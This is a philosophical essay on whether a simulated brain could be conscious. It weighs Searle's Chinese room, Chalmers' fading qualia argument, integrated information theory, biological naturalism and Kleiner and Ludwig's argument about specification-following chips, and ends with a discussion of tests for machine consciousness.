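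Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the characters the rules call for. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Since the man is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

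Some critics replied that a program could instead simulate every neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined the man using a rulebook to open and close valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Chinese answers come out at the far end, but neither the man nor the pipes seem to understand them. According to Searle, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding. He wrote that brains are machines and that a system with some other chemistry might have the same power.

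The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man following the rulebook is only one part of the system. Understanding could be an emergent property of the whole, just as a brain can understand Chinese though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. But something inside a person can have abilities that the person lacks. For example, a computer can run an emulation of an older one, which can open files that none of the host's other programs can read.

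Searle's example also relies on our imagining a man working among some pipes. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. If the man adjusted one valve per second, he would need about three million years to adjust one for every synapse. We have no reliable intuitions about such a system, so the pipes' seeming not to understand is weak evidence that they don't.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, answer the comparison with storms more precisely. They distinguish a system that an observer can merely interpret as a brain from one whose internal states affect one another as a brain's do. A film of a brain is only the first kind. So is a table that lists the right response to every possible series of inputs, because interfering with an entry doesn't have the effects that interfering with a neuron would. A running simulation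 of a brain might be the second kind.

Kanai and Ma then prove that if experience depends only on this internal organization, any system with the same organization has the same experiences. They acknowledge that the theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions. The theorem doesn't show that experience depends only on organization, but it does mean that anyone who thinks a simulated brain would lack experience has to say what the simulation leaves out, not just that it is a simulation.

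### One neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that nothing would be left out, because any two systems with the same functional organization, in enough detail to determine their behaviour, have the same experiences. A functional organization is a set of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which current states and inputs determine the next states and outputs. Systems made of neurons, silicon chips or water pipes could all have the same functional organization.

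Chalmers considers consciousness strongly emergent, but he thinks the extra laws that link experience to the physical world apply to anything with the right organization. A programmer wouldn't need to write these laws into the simulation, because the computer is a physical object and the laws would apply to it.

In his main argument, he assumes the opposite and tries to derive something absurd. Suppose that a silicon copy of your brain, which he calls Robot, behaves exactly as you do but experiences nothing. Surgeons could then gradually turn you into Robot by replacing all your neurons, one at a time, with chips. Each chip responds to every signal just as the neuron did, so your behaviour stays the same throughout.

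Your experience has to disappear somewhere along the way. It might vanish all at once, in which case surgeons could switch a rich inner life on and off by swapping a single neuron back and forth. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known basic law of nature has such sudden jumps.

Otherwise, your experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process, watching a basketball game. Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow and that he has a throbbing headache, but he sees only dull pink and feels only the faintest twinge. He is conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is so unlikely that we should reject the assumption that led to it and conclude that Robot is conscious.

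Searle imagined a patient who notices that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing happening in the patient's brain could amount to horror or a new belief, because the remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done before the operation and the chips only do the work of the missing ones.

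A second version concerns copies whose experiences differ from ours. If you see red where your silicon copy sees blue, then at some point replacing no more than a tenth of the brain must change the colour you see by an amount large enough to notice. Surgeons could install the silicon replacement for that tenth as a spare circuit with a switch. Each time they flipped the switch, an apple would look a different colour to you, but you would not notice the change.

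### Where critics resist

According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on living neurons, Joe's would fade without his noticing, however strange that sounds. Some people who have gone blind after brain damage do insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. But Joe's judgements about his experience stay the same only because the chips guarantee it, so a critic who doesn't believe Robot's claim to be conscious has little reason to believe Joe's.

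In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen looks for a third possibility besides sudden disappearance and fading. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it works as a unit. There could then be a stage at which it is indeterminate whether Joe is conscious at all, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald, so Joe wouldn't be a clearly conscious person who mistakes pink for red.

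Other critics doubt that the chips could exist. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that a chip that did everything a neuron does would have to detect nitric oxide in far too many places. Chalmers replies, fairly, that his principle concerns only systems with the same organization, so it is unaffected if silicon can't have that organization. But then the principle may never apply to any machine that people can build.

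Even if the argument works for chips, it doesn't yet cover a simulation. A brain with a chip in place of each neuron still has billions of separate parts sending signals to one another, whereas an ordinary computer has a few processors that update numbers in memory. To get from one to the other, Chalmers needs a further series of steps, in which parts take over the tasks of other parts until a single one does all the work and keeps records for the rest. He thinks the same reasoning applies at each step. The most developed opposing theory implies that experience would be lost during this series.

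### Four gates and 117 gates

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that experience depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Cutting the connections between them changes how the pair influences its own next state. If each switch instead copies its own last position, separating them changes nothing, because neither affects the other. The theory measures how much influence over its own next state a system would lose if it were cut in the least damaging way. According to the theory, if the answer is zero, the system as a whole has no experience.

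Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, used the theory to compare a small system with a computer that simulates it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises the example. The original system is four logic gates that form an integrated whole. The computer has 117 gates and does everything the original does, but its integrated information as a whole is zero. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little integration, but the amount doesn't depend on what the computer is simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate all the neurons in a human brain without having the brain's experiences.

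Matching every internal state would not be enough either. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems of three units each that behave identically and go through the same sequence of overall states, but differ in integrated information because their units are connected differently. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer.

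Integrated information theory gives a clear answer to what a simulation leaves out, but it faces serious objections. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that some simple circuits, which do nothing anyone would call intelligent, can have an arbitrarily large amount of integrated information. By the theory's measure, a large enough circuit of this kind would be far more conscious than a human being. Tononi accepted this consequence, but most people would take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

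Findlay's team calculated the computer's integration by treating its gates as the units. Kanai and Ma question this choice, because combinations of gates could also be treated as units, and these might interact much more like neurons. The theory also has a rule that each system is conscious only at the scale where its integration is greatest. Without that rule, a simulated brain could have its own experiences even if the gates running it were more integrated at a finer scale.

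Murray Shanahan argued in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that gradually replacing neurons with artificial parts is a problem for integrated information theory. If experience disappears when a computer takes over from the brain, then somewhere in between there is a person whose experience has faded but who still believes it is normal. Supporters of the theory therefore have to accept that a perfectly rational person could be badly wrong about his own experience.

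### Life, and a brain without software

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He thinks experience is rooted in how the brain regulates the body and keeps it alive. Neurons also have to maintain themselves, and some of their activity may serve that purpose. He cites a 2023 study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who proposed that neurons sometimes fire to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. If so, a neuron's signals partly help it survive, whereas a chip that sent the same signals would not need them to survive.

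*Life as Plasmas* (2026) makes a related argument from thermodynamics. It argues that a system has causal power of its own only if its physical material keeps sustaining it against decay, and that a program's states don't sustain themselves this way.

Seth also argues that a brain, unlike a computer, has no division between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine, and this requires using energy to correct errors. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has called this kind of computation "immortal", because the program outlasts the machine. A brain runs on far less power, and Seth infers that any computation it performs is probably "mortal", meaning it is inseparable from the tissue that performs it.

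Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru developed a similar view in 2025. They describe the brain's computation as a mixture of discrete events, such as spikes, and continuous processes, such as electric fields. Processes at each scale of the brain constrain those at the other scales, and the brain's limited energy supply shapes them all. They suggest that a conscious machine might need this kind of physical organization, but not necessarily living cells.

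According to *Is the mind a program?*, recreating a particular brain's experience on any computer that could fit on Earth would require a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, predicts its own future without finer details, and includes everything relevant to the experience. The essay uses ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, to argue that no such description exists. ATP also carries signals between cells, and its breakdown products inhibit neurons and make people sleepy. Including ATP makes the simulation more complicated, and predicting its movements requires still finer details. Brains never need to load new software, so there was no evolutionary pressure to avoid tying signaling to chemistry in this way.

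A reader of the essay replied that no simplified description perfectly predicts a real system, since even a laptop can behave oddly because of a loose wire. Another suggested that fluctuations in ATP might just cause errors that the brain's redundancy corrects. These replies seem right, though limited in scope. The evidence shows that a good simulation would need a lot of detail, but not how much of that detail matters to experience. The essay's argument is also about reproducing exactly the same experience, and a simulation that failed to do that might still have some kind of experience.

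Kanai and Ma reply that defenders of biological naturalism must say what living processes contribute. If metabolism matters because of its effects on neurons, programmers could include those effects in a simulation. If it matters in some other way, someone has to explain how. People under general anaesthetic are alive and their neurons are using energy, so being alive isn't enough for consciousness. Seth agrees, and presents his arguments as reasons for doubt rather than as proof. Nobody has yet explained why a system would have to be alive to feel anything, or why one with the right organization would have to feel anything.

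### Chips that follow the rules

Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, give a different argument, which doesn't depend on any particular theory of consciousness. Engineers check a processor's design before manufacture and test the finished chips to make sure that they do exactly what their specification requires. If consciousness changes what a system does, a conscious chip would have to depart from its specification, which the engineers have ruled out. On that assumption, no system that runs on such chips, including a simulated brain, is conscious.

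Kleiner and Ludwig use a car to illustrate what it means for consciousness to change what a system does. A heavy box in the boot affects how the car corners, but the colour of the seats doesn't. They argue that consciousness must affect what a system does, as the box does, because otherwise nobody could study it. For example, when a volunteer in an experiment presses a button to report seeing a flash, the press is evidence of her experience only if it depends on what she experienced.

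This is a good argument for the ordinary sense of making a difference, but their formal definition is stricter:

S is conscious ⇒ k_M ≠ k_T

Here k_T is the course of events that a physical theory predicts for the system S, and k_M is the course of events according to a theory of consciousness. A conscious system must therefore depart from the physical theory's predictions. The box in the boot makes a car depart from the predictions of a theory that ignores luggage, but not from Newton's laws applied to the car and box together. Similarly, if an experience is a physical process in the brain, it can move a finger without departing from physics.

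Kleiner and Ludwig try to close this gap with a lemma stating that a departure from a higher-level theory implies a departure from the more basic theory beneath it. The loaded car is a counterexample. The lemma holds only if the two theories already make the same predictions, which they don't if the higher-level theory leaves something out. Without the lemma, the proof covers only a consciousness that changes what basic physics predicts. That would be close to strong emergence, and nobody has found evidence of such changes in the brain.

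The claim about chips is also less certain than it seems. A specification defines which bits are 0 and which are 1, and a circuit may read any voltage above a threshold as a 1. Consciousness could therefore raise a voltage from 0.90 to 0.91 without changing any bits. Kleiner and Ludwig rule this out by definition, because they count an AI system as conscious only if its computation determines that it is, whatever happens at finer levels. Anyone who thinks experience depends on the hardware would reject that definition.

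They handle manufacturing faults better. Faults are mostly random, they point out, and one would expect the effects of consciousness to be systematic.

If consciousness did change the physics of neurons, programmers could add that change to the simulation as long as it was known and computable, as with any other strongly emergent power. The simulated brain would then behave correctly, but its chips would still follow their specification, so by Kleiner and Ludwig's argument it would still not be conscious.

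### What could a test add?

An accurate simulation of a person with toothache will say yes if someone asks whether it hurts, because its simulated neurons do what the real ones would do. Since the simulation behaves just as the person would, neither a longer interview nor a program trained to tell the copy from the original could show whether it feels pain.

Functionalists can use this to argue for their side. Every step that leads to the word "yes" in the brain has a counterpart in the simulation. If those steps explain the word without any experience in the simulation, they seem to explain it without any in the brain, and pain would play no part in causing our own reports of it. That conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who denies that the simulation has experiences. But different things can have the same effect. An electric car runs without petrol, and it doesn't follow that petrol plays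 no part in moving a petrol car. Pain might produce the word in a brain while something else produces it in a computer.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test in which surgeons replace part of a person's brain with a chip and ask whether anything is missing. If the person reports that half the room has gone dark, the chip has failed to send the signals that the original tissue would have sent, since with those signals the person would have said that everything looked normal. The fault might therefore be in the chip's function and not in its material. If the chip sends all the right signals, the person will report no change whether or not their experience has changed. Chalmers concedes that the outcome of such an experiment is certain in advance, though he expects that people who went through it would be convinced. The test can find bad chips, but it can't show whether experience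 depends on more than function.

Investigators can also look inside a machine for features that theories link to consciousness, instead of relying on its verbal reports. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 such indicators, drawn from several neuroscientific theories. One comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.

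The indicators could reveal a real omission in a poor simulation, such as one that reproduced speech but had no such broadcast. They can't help assess an accurate simulation of a human brain, because it would have nearly all of them. Butlin and colleagues also assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and they left out integrated information theory because it conflicts with that assumption. An investigator who started from that theory would reach the opposite conclusion about the same computer.

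| View | Ordinary computer simulating every neuron | One chip in place of each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Experience depends on functional organization (Chalmers) | Conscious | Conscious |
| Experience depends on physical integration (Findlay and colleagues) | Not conscious as a whole | Possibly conscious, if the chips affect one another as neurons do |
| Only living things have experiences (Seth) | Not conscious | Probably not conscious |
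| Consciousness changes a system's physical behaviour (Kleiner and Ludwig) | Not conscious | Not conscious, if engineers have verified the chips |

Both machines in the table behave exactly like the original person, so watching them can't show which of the four views is right. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this point to object to integrated information theory. For any network with feedback loops, one can build a network without loops that gives the same responses. According to the theory, the network without loops has no experience, but no experiment based on responses could confirm this.

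*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that researchers must first compare theories by how well they explain human consciousness, and can then apply the best one to machines. Researchers have begun making these comparisons. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a study of 256 people that tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory. The results agreed with some predictions of each theory and contradicted others.

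Studies of people can count against a theory of consciousness. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, so experience doesn't depend simply on having a large number of living neurons. Supporters of integrated information theory point out that the cerebellum consists of many separate circuits with little integration. But the cerebellum also does a different job from the rest of the brain, so a functionalist can explain the same fact equally well.

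Every person known to be conscious is alive, has a highly integrated brain and has the functional organization of a human being. Investigators can compare people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthetic, but the brain's integration and its functioning change together. To separate them, investigators would need a subject that functions like a human brain but is neither alive nor highly integrated, such as an accurate simulation of a brain. They could then find out whether it was conscious only by asking it or by relying on one of the theories they were trying to test.
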